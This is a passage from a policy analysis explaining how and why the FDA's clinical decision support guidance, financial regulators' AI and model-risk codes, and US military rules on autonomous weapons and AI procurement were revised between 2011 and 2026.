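- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A program that fails any of these remains a device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA published drafts of its interpretation in 2017 and 2019, and a final version in September 2022.

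Most of the argument since then has been about what counts as a recommendation. The FDA (2022) took a narrow view, which included a prioritized list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat but excluded a single specific treatment, a risk score for a particular disease, and anything meant for an urgent decision. The FDA cited automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It thought clinicians would be more likely to accept a wrong answer if the software offered no others or they had no time to consider alternatives.

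The FDA's final guidance on clinical decision support software was stricter than its 2019 draft. Under the draft, the FDA would not have enforced the rules on some software, depending on risk, but the final version removed that policy, according to the National Law Review. Some of the reasons for the changes are documented. Medmarc's *FDA Encountering Strong Opposition to CDS Final Guidance* reports that the FDA dropped an international framework for classifying risk in response to comments on the draft. The final guidance's examples also reflected three years of reviewing developers' proposals, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*.

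The Michigan study's influence on the FDA's guidance is an inference. A newsletter item, *FDA's new AI guidelines create uncertain future* (2022), called the mention of sepsis "hardly accidental" and pointed to investigations of Epic's tool by the health news site STAT. MedTech Dive also mentioned the new rule and the study together. But the FDA never mentions Epic or the study in the body of the guidance, and it cites a 2004 conference paper for automation bias. Both drafts came before the study, so it can't have started the process, but it may well have made sepsis an obvious example of a distinction the FDA was already making.

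The new line also did not quickly change what hospitals did. In April 2024 the FDA authorized an AI sepsis tool for the first time. The tool, made by Prenosis, uses 22 measurements to estimate the risk of sepsis within 24 hours. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using other sepsis tools that the FDA had not reviewed.

Developers split over the FDA's 2022 guidance. According to MedTech Dive, Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis software, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing heart algorithms, found its clarity helpful. A company that expects to seek FDA authorization has less to fear from a strict rule than one that hoped to avoid seeking it. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a trade group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance, according to *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, February 2023). The coalition argued that the FDA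 had exceeded its legal authority and would discourage innovation. It wanted software to be able to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment without counting as a medical device, and did not want a program to count as a medical device just because it was used for urgent decisions.

Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor and then the senior Republican on the Senate's health committee, made similar complaints in an April 2024 letter (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). He asked the FDA what evidence of automation bias it had reviewed and whether any reports of harm to patients supported its concern. These were fair questions, since a 2004 paper is weak support for a rule about modern hospital software. The Michigan study would not have fully answered them either. It showed that a model performed badly, which is a good reason to test such models, but it did not measure whether doctors trusted the model too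 much.

### The FDA loosens it in 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new text on January 29. The reissue, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is the current version. The FDA still holds that software giving one specific answer fails the test for a recommendation. However, it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

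| Software for health professionals | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized list of treatment options | Not a device | Not a device |
| One specific antibiotic, based on symptoms and history | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, based on routine data | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
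| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Device |

In 2022 the FDA classed software as a device if it identified a specific approved chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy. In 2026 its examples of non-devices included a program that uses the same kind of information to tell a doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which the FDA approved a drug. The two functions differ slightly, but a developer could probably turn one into the other by rewording the output.

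Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) described helpful clarifications rather than a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, saw a broader reading of the exemption and worried about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. Both views are defensible. Moving urgency from the third criterion to the fourth made no practical difference, and a March 2026 presentation by FDA staff members Faruq and Deoras, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, still listed sepsis alarms as devices, so tools like Epic's gained nothing. Makers of slower risk scores gained a good deal, although the FDA can withdraw its decision not to enforce the rules more easily than it could reverse a new interpretation of the law.

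The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. He also told an electronics trade show that the FDA must "adapt with the times", according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, had argued that the 2022 approach could keep advanced tools out of electronic health records, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. These statements suggest that new AI capabilities may have prompted the revision, but the 2026 text contains almost nothing about AI. It includes "AI/ML techniques" in a list of methods in parentheses, exactly as the 2022 text did. Covington noted that the FDA had not explained how it would treat medical chatbots for clinicians, and had left tools for patients to other guidance.

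The change of administration fits the timing better. The National Law Review (2026) connected the revision to the Trump administration's promise to deregulate AI, and Gonzalez and Newberger also read it as part of a push for deregulation. On the same day, the FDA loosened its policy on wearable devices that estimate measures such as blood pressure. It revised both documents without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger found unusual for changes of this size. Cassidy had criticized the 2022 guidance partly because the FDA had not given the public enough say. The 2026 revision gave the critics much of what they wanted, but the FDA consulted the public even less than it had in 2022.

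The change of administration explains only part of the revision. In July 2025, when Makary was already in charge, the FDA sent the wearable maker WHOOP a warning letter about its blood pressure feature, taking a position that it abandoned six months later. And in February 2023, almost two years before President Trump returned to office, the coalition's petition had already asked for a single recommendation to be allowed. In Kingdon's terms, the new administration opened a policy window for a solution the industry already had. That explains most of the timing of the main change, and the petition explains its content.

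One small edit appears to come from the administration. In 2022 the FDA advised developers to describe their data by characteristics such as "sex, gender, ethnicity", so that doctors could judge whether the data represented their patients. In the January 29 version, the FDA removed "gender" from that list and from an example about bone scans. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in January 2025 to use "sex" rather than "gender" in their documents. The FDA gave no reason for the change, so the link to that order is an inference, but neither automation bias nor the coalition's main requests would explain it.

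## Why have codes for AI in finance been revised?

Financial regulators have rarely rewritten their general principles on AI. They have usually supplemented them with more detailed documents. In Singapore and Hong Kong, generative AI prompted much of that extra detail. US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance in 2026, probably more because of industry complaints and a change of administration than new technology. The most famous scandal in the field, over credit limits on the Apple Card, does not seem to have changed any code.

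Four other bodies have written or proposed relevant rules. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is a central bank and financial regulator, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises banks. In the United States, state insurance regulators write common texts through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates brokers and investment advisers.

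| Date | Issuer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | OCC and Federal Reserve | Guidance on model risk (SR 11-7) |
| June 2017 | FDIC | Adopts the 2011 guidance |
| November 2018 | MAS | FEAT principles |
| November 2019 | HKMA | Principles on AI, and on consumer protection |
| August 2020 | NAIC | Principles on AI |
| July 2023 | SEC | Proposed rule on predictive analytics |
| December 2023 | NAIC | Model bulletin on insurers' AI |
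| August 2024 | HKMA | Consumer protection guidance on generative AI |
| June 2025 | SEC | Withdrawal of the 2023 proposal |
| November 2025 | MAS | Draft guidelines on AI risk management |
| April 2026 | OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC | New guidance replaces that of 2011 |
| October 2026 | MAS | Final guidelines |

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, what a bond is worth and which payments look like money laundering. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve told banks how to manage the risks of these models. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The agencies worried that models might contain errors and that people might use sound models for the wrong purpose.

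Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which mortgages will default. Under SR 11-7, the developers should explain what the model is for, justify its theory and data, and test it under a range of conditions. People with no stake in the model's approval should then validate it by checking its reasoning, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, somebody has to explain the gap. The board and senior managers should set policies, keep an inventory of the bank's models and have auditors check that staff follow the rules. The agencies also wanted banks to review every model at least once a year.

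SR 11-7 doesn't mention AI, but its definition of a model covers machine learning. It defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to data to produce quantitative estimates. Banks could therefore apply the guidance to machine learning systems for credit scoring and fraud detection without waiting for it to be reworded.

Regulators also left SR 11-7 unchanged after a serious incident. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, shortly after the bank had adopted a new model that roughly halved its estimate of their risk. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets, one of which divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. Regulators fined the bank, but they had little reason to change the guidance. The bank had breached it, and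 proper validation would probably have caught the mistake.

For the next decade the agencies only added to the text. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. In 2021 the agencies issued a statement on models that detect money laundering, and the OCC published a booklet for its examiners. That year the agencies also asked the public about banks' use of AI, but they issued no AI guidance in response.

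### The replacement of April 2026

The agencies kept the core of the 2011 framework but made it less prescriptive, according to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*. A model now has to be a "complex" quantitative method, and the OCC excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. JPMorgan's 2012 model would still count because it estimated risk statistically, even though the error was in spreadsheet arithmetic. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which is 30 times the FDIC's old threshold. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually complex or numerous.

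The agencies left out generative AI and AI agents, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the new text still covers other AI models. A bank therefore has guidance on how to validate a conventional machine learning model that scores loan applicants, but no equivalent guidance for a chatbot that explains a refusal to the applicant. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to sort out many such concerns themselves. Banks must still follow the laws on lending and on operating safely.

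In 2021 the agencies had already adopted a rule that examiners would not criticize a bank merely for departing from guidance, so the sentence about non-compliance was not new policy, though it looks like the most dramatic loosening. Even after that rule, many banks had treated SR 11-7 as close to mandatory. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on it, so the largest banks may keep most of their old procedures.

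Technology is the weakest of the agencies' stated reasons, because the new text excludes generative AI, the most important recent advance in modeling. A revision prompted mainly by such advances would probably have covered it. The agencies excluded it because it was "novel and rapidly evolving", and left it to a planned request for information. In July, almost three months later, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

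Industry feedback better explains the content of the revised guidance, because a higher size threshold, a narrower definition and less prescriptive validation all reduce work for banks. But it doesn't explain the date very well. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* quotes the Federal Reserve's letter, which refers to feedback "accumulated over the past fifteen years", and banks had presumably been complaining for much of that time.

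The change of administration better explains the timing. In 2025 new officials took over supervision at all three agencies, and they favored lighter oversight tailored to a bank's size and risks. The OCC issued its bulletin for community banks that October, and the agencies replaced the whole document six months later. No public record shows that the White House asked for this, so the link is an inference. As with the FDA's January 2026 revision, new leaders seem to have acted on requests the industry had made before they arrived.

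### Singapore's path from principles to guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) decided to cover generative AI in its guidance. It had started in 2018 with the FEAT principles, named for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. There are 14, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. Under these principles, firms should justify using personal attributes in automated decisions, and those decisions should meet at least the same ethical standards as human ones.

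A bank could agree with every FEAT principle and still not know how to test a credit model for fairness, so in 2019 MAS set up a consortium called Veritas to work this out. Its first method, published in January 2021, was for assessing fairness and had five steps: describe what the system is for and whom it might harm, look for bias in the data and model, measure any disadvantage, justify the use of personal attributes, and plan how to monitor the results. The members tried it on credit scoring and customer marketing. They later added methods for the other three principles and released an expanded software toolkit in 2023, all without MAS needing to revise FEAT.

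Generative AI prompted the next stage. After the advances of late 2022, MAS began Project MindForge with the industry to study the technology's risks, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*. The project produced a risk framework in November 2023. MAS then reviewed firms' practices. It published its observations, including some on generative AI, in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*.

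In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed AI guidelines for every financial institution it supervises. The law firm Hogan Lovells attributes the proposal to the growing use and complexity of AI in finance and to increasing risks such as hallucinations, security weaknesses and leaks of personal data. Nobody has pointed to a particular failure at a Singapore bank.

Under the draft, firms would list their uses of AI and rate each one on how much harm a failure could do, how complex the technology is, and how far the firm relies on it without human checks. A tool that suggests titles for internal memos would score low on all three, while a system that rejects insurance claims by itself would score high. High-risk systems would need independent validation, and firms would have to be able to switch systems off, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show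 MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. Firms would also decide which model changes are large enough to require revalidation. Much of this resembles SR 11-7, so MAS was extending to generative AI the kind of controls that US agencies soon declined to apply to it.

The consultation ran until January 31, 2026. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms, wrote that it strongly supported the aim of responsible adoption. MAS later reported "strong support" for an approach that relies on principles and adjusts to risk. That is believable because the approach leaves firms a lot of discretion, but firms may still have disliked some of the requirements.

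MAS issued the final guidelines on October 7, 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and take effect in two stages: the parts on oversight and risk management systems on October 7, 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capability a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft covered the same four areas, and the clearest change is the longer timetable. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) reported that MAS had proposed a 12-month transition, so firms gained an extra year for the most technical parts. Industry feedback is the likely reason, because extra time mainly benefits the firms that have to build the controls.

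When MAS announced the final version, it also emphasized the risks of AI that firms buy from others. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists this among four key expectations. The draft had already included it among the life cycle controls, so only the emphasis may have changed.

Recent events explain little of the guidelines' main text. According to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), MAS and Singapore's banks formed a taskforce on the cyber risks of frontier AI models in July 2026. But the draft guidelines were already eight months old by then. The taskforce may have made the subject feel more urgent without prompting the guidelines.

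AI agents are already prompting further documents. According to Lim's *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (2026), MAS started working with firms on safeguards in July 2026 because agents were increasingly carrying out tasks by themselves. In November it proposed a protocol that would help a financial institution determine an agent's identity, authority and mandate (Tan's *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (2026)). If a program asks a bank to move $5,000, the bank needs to know whose program it is and whether the owner allowed that payment. MAS also plans to ask firms what other guidance on agents would be useful in 2027, when the final guidelines will have only just started to apply.

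### Hong Kong and the insurance commissioners

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority published 12 high-level principles on AI on November 1, 2019, including principles on the board's accountability, validation, explainability and contingency plans. Four days later it added guidance on protecting consumers when banks use AI and large data sets. In August 2024 it extended the consumer guidance to generative AI and added safeguards. It said banks should keep a human involved in the decisions of customer-facing systems in the early stages, and should consider letting customers opt out and ask for a person.

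The HKMA kept its earlier principles and supplemented them to address the new features of generative AI, such as its tendency to produce confident false answers. Hong Kong's securities regulator followed in November 2024 with its own circular on language models, which classifies their use for investment recommendations as high-risk.

US insurance commissioners did something similar, though generative AI was a smaller part of the reason. The 2020 principles of their association, the NAIC, drew on principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted a year earlier. The commissioners added a call to avoid proxy discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral factor, such as a postcode, stands in for race or another protected trait. The principles had no legal force.

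In December 2023 the commissioners adopted a model bulletin, a text that each state can issue to its own insurers. It states that existing laws on unfair practices apply to decisions insurers make with AI. It also calls for insurers to keep a written program for managing their AI systems, including those they buy, and lists what regulators may request in an investigation. About half the states had issued it by 2025.

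The bulletin defines generative AI, so ChatGPT clearly influenced the wording, but most of the requirements would also suit an ordinary pricing model. Colorado had passed its own law on insurers' algorithms in 2021, and a common bulletin gave other states an alternative to writing separate rules. This may have mattered more than any new AI model. By 2025 the commissioners were drafting a tool to help examiners assess insurers' AI and asking whether they needed a model law, which would be binding in states that enacted it.

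### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

In 2021, after small investors rushed to buy shares of the retailer GameStop through trading apps, the SEC asked the public about features that encourage people to trade. In July 2023 it proposed a rule requiring brokers and advisers that used predictive technology with investors to check whether the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investors'. If it did, the firm would have to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect.

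Suppose a broker's app detects that users trade more when they get a message at 9 a.m., and the broker earns money on each trade. Under the proposal, the broker could not continue this practice just by disclosing it. The SEC argued that disclosure works badly when software adjusts to each user's behavior at a scale investors can't follow.

The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to two. Trade associations for brokers and fund managers then opposed it in their comments, arguing that the definition of the technology was so broad that it could include ordinary spreadsheets, and that existing rules already dealt with conflicts of interest. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, supported the proposal. The industry had a strong commercial interest in defeating the rule, but its point about the definition was a good one, because a rule meant for manipulative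 apps could have required firms to review a simple retirement calculator.

President Trump's return to office only partly explains the proposal's failure, because the SEC had already given up on adopting the 2023 text as it stood. By the summer of 2024, months before the election, the SEC's published agenda listed a second proposal instead of a final rule, even though Gary Gensler, who had championed the original, was still chair. The comments are the most likely reason. A court ruling that June may also have contributed, because it struck down SEC rules for private funds and narrowed a legal power on which part of the proposal depended.

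The second proposal never appeared. Gensler left in January 2025, and in June the SEC, under its new chair Paul Atkins, withdrew the 2023 proposal along with 13 others on subjects as different as cybersecurity and shareholder votes. It said it would publish a new proposal if it decided to act later. A new chair clearing away his predecessor's agenda can explain a withdrawal on that scale, but opposition to this one rule can't. The industry probably defeated the 2023 wording, and the change of administration ended the attempt to write a narrower version.

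### The Apple Card complaints

On November 7, 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported a similar gap in his household. Many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

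In March 2021, the department reported that it had examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit histories, for example if one has only been an authorized user on the other's card. The department did criticize the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

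The finding left some questions of fairness open. A woman may have a thin credit history because her household put its loans in her husband's name, and a lender can lawfully count that against her. The department wrote that laws on credit discrimination needed strengthening. The complaints exposed a real problem, but it had more to do with how credit histories work than with a biased algorithm.

The complaints do not appear to have led to any of the code changes above. MAS had included fairness in its principles a year earlier, and the HKMA had published both of its 2019 texts within the week before Hansson's post. The NAIC's principles came nine months after the complaints, but they concern insurance and developed from an earlier international text that predates the complaints. US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7 more than six years after the complaints, and none of their stated reasons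 concerns the Apple Card. The complaints may have influenced the supervisors' 2021 request for information on AI, in which they asked about fair lending, but the request does not single out the Apple Card.

One reason may be that US law had banned sex discrimination in lending since 1974. If the department had found discrimination, it could have punished the bank without a new code. Apple changed the product instead, announcing in April 2021 that two people could co-own an account and build credit together. It cited the poor understanding of how credit scores work when two people share a card.

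### Do general rules need fewer rewrites?

A rule that names a technique goes out of date when the technique does, but a requirement that independent people check a bank's models can survive many changes in how the models work. SR 11-7 supports this argument, since it lasted 15 years and covered machine learning without new wording. FEAT has lasted eight years so far.

However, a text can last a long time without being well drafted. It can survive because nobody can agree on a better one, and three US agencies had to agree on the 2026 guidance. It can also survive because it requires so little that no new technology conflicts with it. A rule such as "be fair" will never need updating, but it doesn't help a bank choose between two credit models.

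Generative AI fits the assumptions behind SR 11-7 less well than other machine learning does. The 2011 definition required a model's output to be quantitative. A model that predicts loan defaults might give a borrower a 3% chance of missing payments, whereas a language model writes a paragraph. The bank relies on that paragraph, although one could argue that the language model is also quantitative because it calculates a probability for each possible next word.

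Validation is harder too. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but a summary of a customer's complaint has no single correct version. The bank can still have people grade a sample of summaries or check them for missing important facts. The model's design may be harder to check, because the supplier may not reveal the training data and may update the model without the bank's involvement. This problem was not entirely new, since SR 11-7 covered products from outside suppliers.

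Despite these difficulties, the US agencies could have included generative AI by widening the definition and telling banks to test samples of its written answers. A regulator can cover the technology with broad requirements, as MAS did after a long consultation with the firms concerned. The US agencies had some reason for caution, because detailed advice on fast-changing products could soon be wrong. But banks already using those products have to decide now how to test them.

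The FEAT principles have stayed the same, but MAS and its partners have added testing methods, a risk framework, guidelines and a handbook. The need for these supplements seems to weaken the case for general rules. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore's MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit* reports that the handbook, published in March 2026, will get periodic updates. Because the practical advice is separate from the principles, specialists can revise it without reopening debate over them. But a firm that reads only the principles will miss most of what its supervisor expects.

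The general rules may be harder to apply to AI agents than they have been to chatbots. A bank can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent can pay a bill before anyone checks its decision. Validating the agent's model wouldn't establish whether the customer had authorized the payment, or who should bear the loss if not. Those are partly questions of payments law, so MAS is working on agents' identity and authority as well as on how firms manage their models.

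## Why have military rules on AI been revised?

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, went ten years without substantial change, and the Pentagon kept most of the policy when it rewrote the directive in 2023. Then, between January and June 2026, the Trump administration redefined "responsible AI", revoked limits President Biden had set in 2024 and ordered a second rewrite of the directive. The change of administration explains most of these revisions, though wars in Ukraine and Iran made the subject more urgent, and a dispute with Anthropic probably accounts for a few clauses. NATO and Britain have also revised their rules, with much less disruption.

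### The 2012 directive

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy on November 21, 2012. It was the first US policy on autonomy in weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Its central definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, was that an autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the targets and the machine only helps to find or hit them.

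The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be narrow. If an operator sees a column of tanks on a screen and fires a missile that homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the column. If the operator instead sends a drone to search a valley and attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous. The glossary in the Department of Defense's 2023 text states that a particular formation of tanks can count as a target that a person has selected, but a model of tank can't.

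The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and puts most autonomous weapons through two rounds of approval by senior officials. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, though people often assume it does. In the first round, under the 2023 text, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, and that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it can't finish an attack within the planned time and area. They also need a preliminary legal review and test plans. In the second round, before the weapon is fielded, they need test results.

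The main exemption from this review is for operator-supervised defensive systems that shoot at objects rather than people, such as a ship's gun that destroys incoming missiles. If a sailor had to approve each shot, the gun would often fire too late.

No single event clearly caused the 2012 directive. Human Rights Watch's first call for a ban on "killer robots" can't have prompted it, because the call came only two days earlier, too little time to write a 15-page directive and clear it through the Pentagon. The directive concentrated on preventing failures that lead to "unintended engagements", which describes two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq well. US Patriot batteries mistook a British jet and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The connection is an inference, because the accidents happened nine years before the directive.

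In May 2017 the Pentagon issued Change 1, an administrative update that put a new date on the cover but left the definitions, the review and the exemptions unchanged.

### The 2023 reissue

Kathleen Hicks, Carter's successor under President Biden, approved a full replacement on January 25, 2023.

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | No further intervention by "a human operator" | No further intervention by "an operator" |
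| Standard for human involvement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same |
| Senior review | Three officials, twice | Three officials, twice, with some different titles |
| Exempt defensive systems | Those protecting crewed platforms and installations | Also those protecting deployed drones and uncrewed vessels |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Covers the review, except the legal part | Covers the review, with no stated exception |
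| AI ethics | No principles | Must follow the Pentagon's five AI principles |
| Help for program offices | None specified | Flowchart and working group |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. The 2023 directive drops the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person. The reviewers' titles changed partly because the Pentagon had split its acquisition office in two. The change to the waiver is harder to judge. The new wording no longer exempts the legal review from being waived, but another part of the directive requires one for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

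The wider exemption loosens the rules. Under the old text, a supervised gun was exempt from senior review if it protected a ship with a crew. The exemption now also covers guns that protect robot boats. At the same time, the Pentagon tightened the rules for weapons that use AI by requiring tests of whether the AI is robust and whether engineers can quickly reprogram it. Breaking Defense reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24 without any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Experts told the outlet that the flowchart and the working group would make the process easier to follow.

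In the Department of Defense announcement, Hicks cited "dramatic advances in technology" as a reason for updating the 2012 directive. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities office, told reporters that one aim was for people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the directive the same way. He called the update "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). According to an article from DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology program, leaders thought the 2012 text was sound but due for some tweaks after a decade.

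Under Pentagon rules, a directive issued in 2012 expired after ten years unless officials reissued it. The new version came out two months after the tenth anniversary, so a scheduled review probably determined the timing. Officials added the passages on AI because the technology had changed, and they added the flowchart because the old text had confused people.

Human Rights Watch (2023) found the revision inadequate. Its best point is that neither version defines an "appropriate level" of human judgment or specifies who decides. An officer who studies each target for ten minutes and one who approves a search area the size of a city could both claim to meet the standard. The Pentagon has long argued, correctly, that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, but this flexibility also makes the standard very hard to breach.

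Human Rights Watch also objected that the Pentagon had replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds less like a legal duty. An official told campaigners that the change followed house style. That explanation is plausible, because weapons still "must" have senior approval under the new text.

Outsiders can't easily tell how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. This makes it hard to test any later claim that the review causes delay or prevents accidents.

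### The five principles and "any lawful use"

The principles that Hicks added to the directive date from February 2020, when Mark Esper, Defense Secretary in President Trump's first term, adopted them for all of the Pentagon's AI. They have one-word titles:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes steps to minimize unintended bias.
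- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how the system works, and others can audit it.
- Reliable: each system has defined uses, and testers check that it is safe and effective for them.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

A board of outside advisers, many of them from technology companies and universities, drafted the principles after more than a year of consultation. The consultation began in 2018, the same year Google employees protested over Project Maven, and the Pentagon needed engineers willing to work with it. The protest therefore probably had some influence, although the Pentagon was also writing its first AI strategy at the time.

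The principles were so general that a program office could agree with them without changing its work. The 2023 directive gave them more force by requiring the three senior officials to verify, before approving a weapon that uses AI, that there were plans to follow the principles.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that took a different view of responsibility. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that he wanted an "AI-first" military. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and considered moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Under the heading of clarifying "responsible AI", he rejected diversity programs and "social ideology", and called for models that answer objectively and have no usage restrictions beyond the law. He also set up a board that could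 waive internal requirements, including some on testing, unless a statute imposed them.

Hegseth did not formally repeal the five principles, and the 2023 directive still quotes them. But he told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo, which gave them a reason to ignore or reinterpret the principles. The "equitable" principle is most at risk, although much of what it covers has nothing to do with social ideology. For example, a program that learned to recognize vehicles mainly from pictures of deserts may fail in snow, which is an unintended bias that any commander would want fixed, whatever their politics.

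The memo gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it.

The clause also makes the wording of Directive 3000.09 more important. US law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons as such, so a supplier that has signed the clause relies on general law and the Pentagon's own policies to limit what the military does with its model. The law of war still requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, including the reviews and tests it requires, without asking the supplier or Congress.

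### Presidential memorandum NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, orders an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. It also requires a review of the directive every year after that, because AI's capabilities are changing quickly. CSIS described this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the old ten-year limit also set a much looser schedule.

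Other provisions require agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum calls for contracts and systems that would prevent a supplier from remotely turning on a filter to refuse certain requests, even if it decided that the military was misusing its model. Officials would also have to approve any safety update that changed the model's behavior before the supplier could make it.

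As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The rule covers subcontractors too, so a company can't avoid it by selling its model through another firm. An agency that can't do without a supplier may grant a waiver of up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

Finally, President Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A framework issued with the Biden memorandum had prohibited agencies from using AI for some purposes, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights or removing human control from decisions on using nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to assess the risks of other high-impact uses. NSPM-11 revoked the memorandum's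 "associated guidance", which presumably includes this framework.

The new memorandum still forbids unlawful surveillance, keeps commanders accountable, and calls for AI that people can monitor and correct. It also gives officials 90 days to write a replacement governance policy. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, while the old framework named specific practices. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may add limits or remove some.

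The deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 was September 3. As of early December 2026, the 2023 version appears to be the latest public text, and there appears to be no announcement that Hegseth has signed an update. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished an update without releasing it. It published both earlier versions, so keeping a new one secret would be a significant change.

### The argument over speed

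The administration argues that old rules hold back weapons that US forces need. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites surging demand for AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Outside the administration, Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, wrote that the memorandum took meaningful steps to modernize defense and intelligence institutions.

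The directive's rule on modified weapons gives this argument some force. An approved weapon needs senior review again if engineers change its algorithms, targets or operating environment so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. In Ukraine, drone makers may change their software within weeks because the enemy has found a new way to jam their drones. Three busy senior Pentagon officials can't sensibly review each new version twice.

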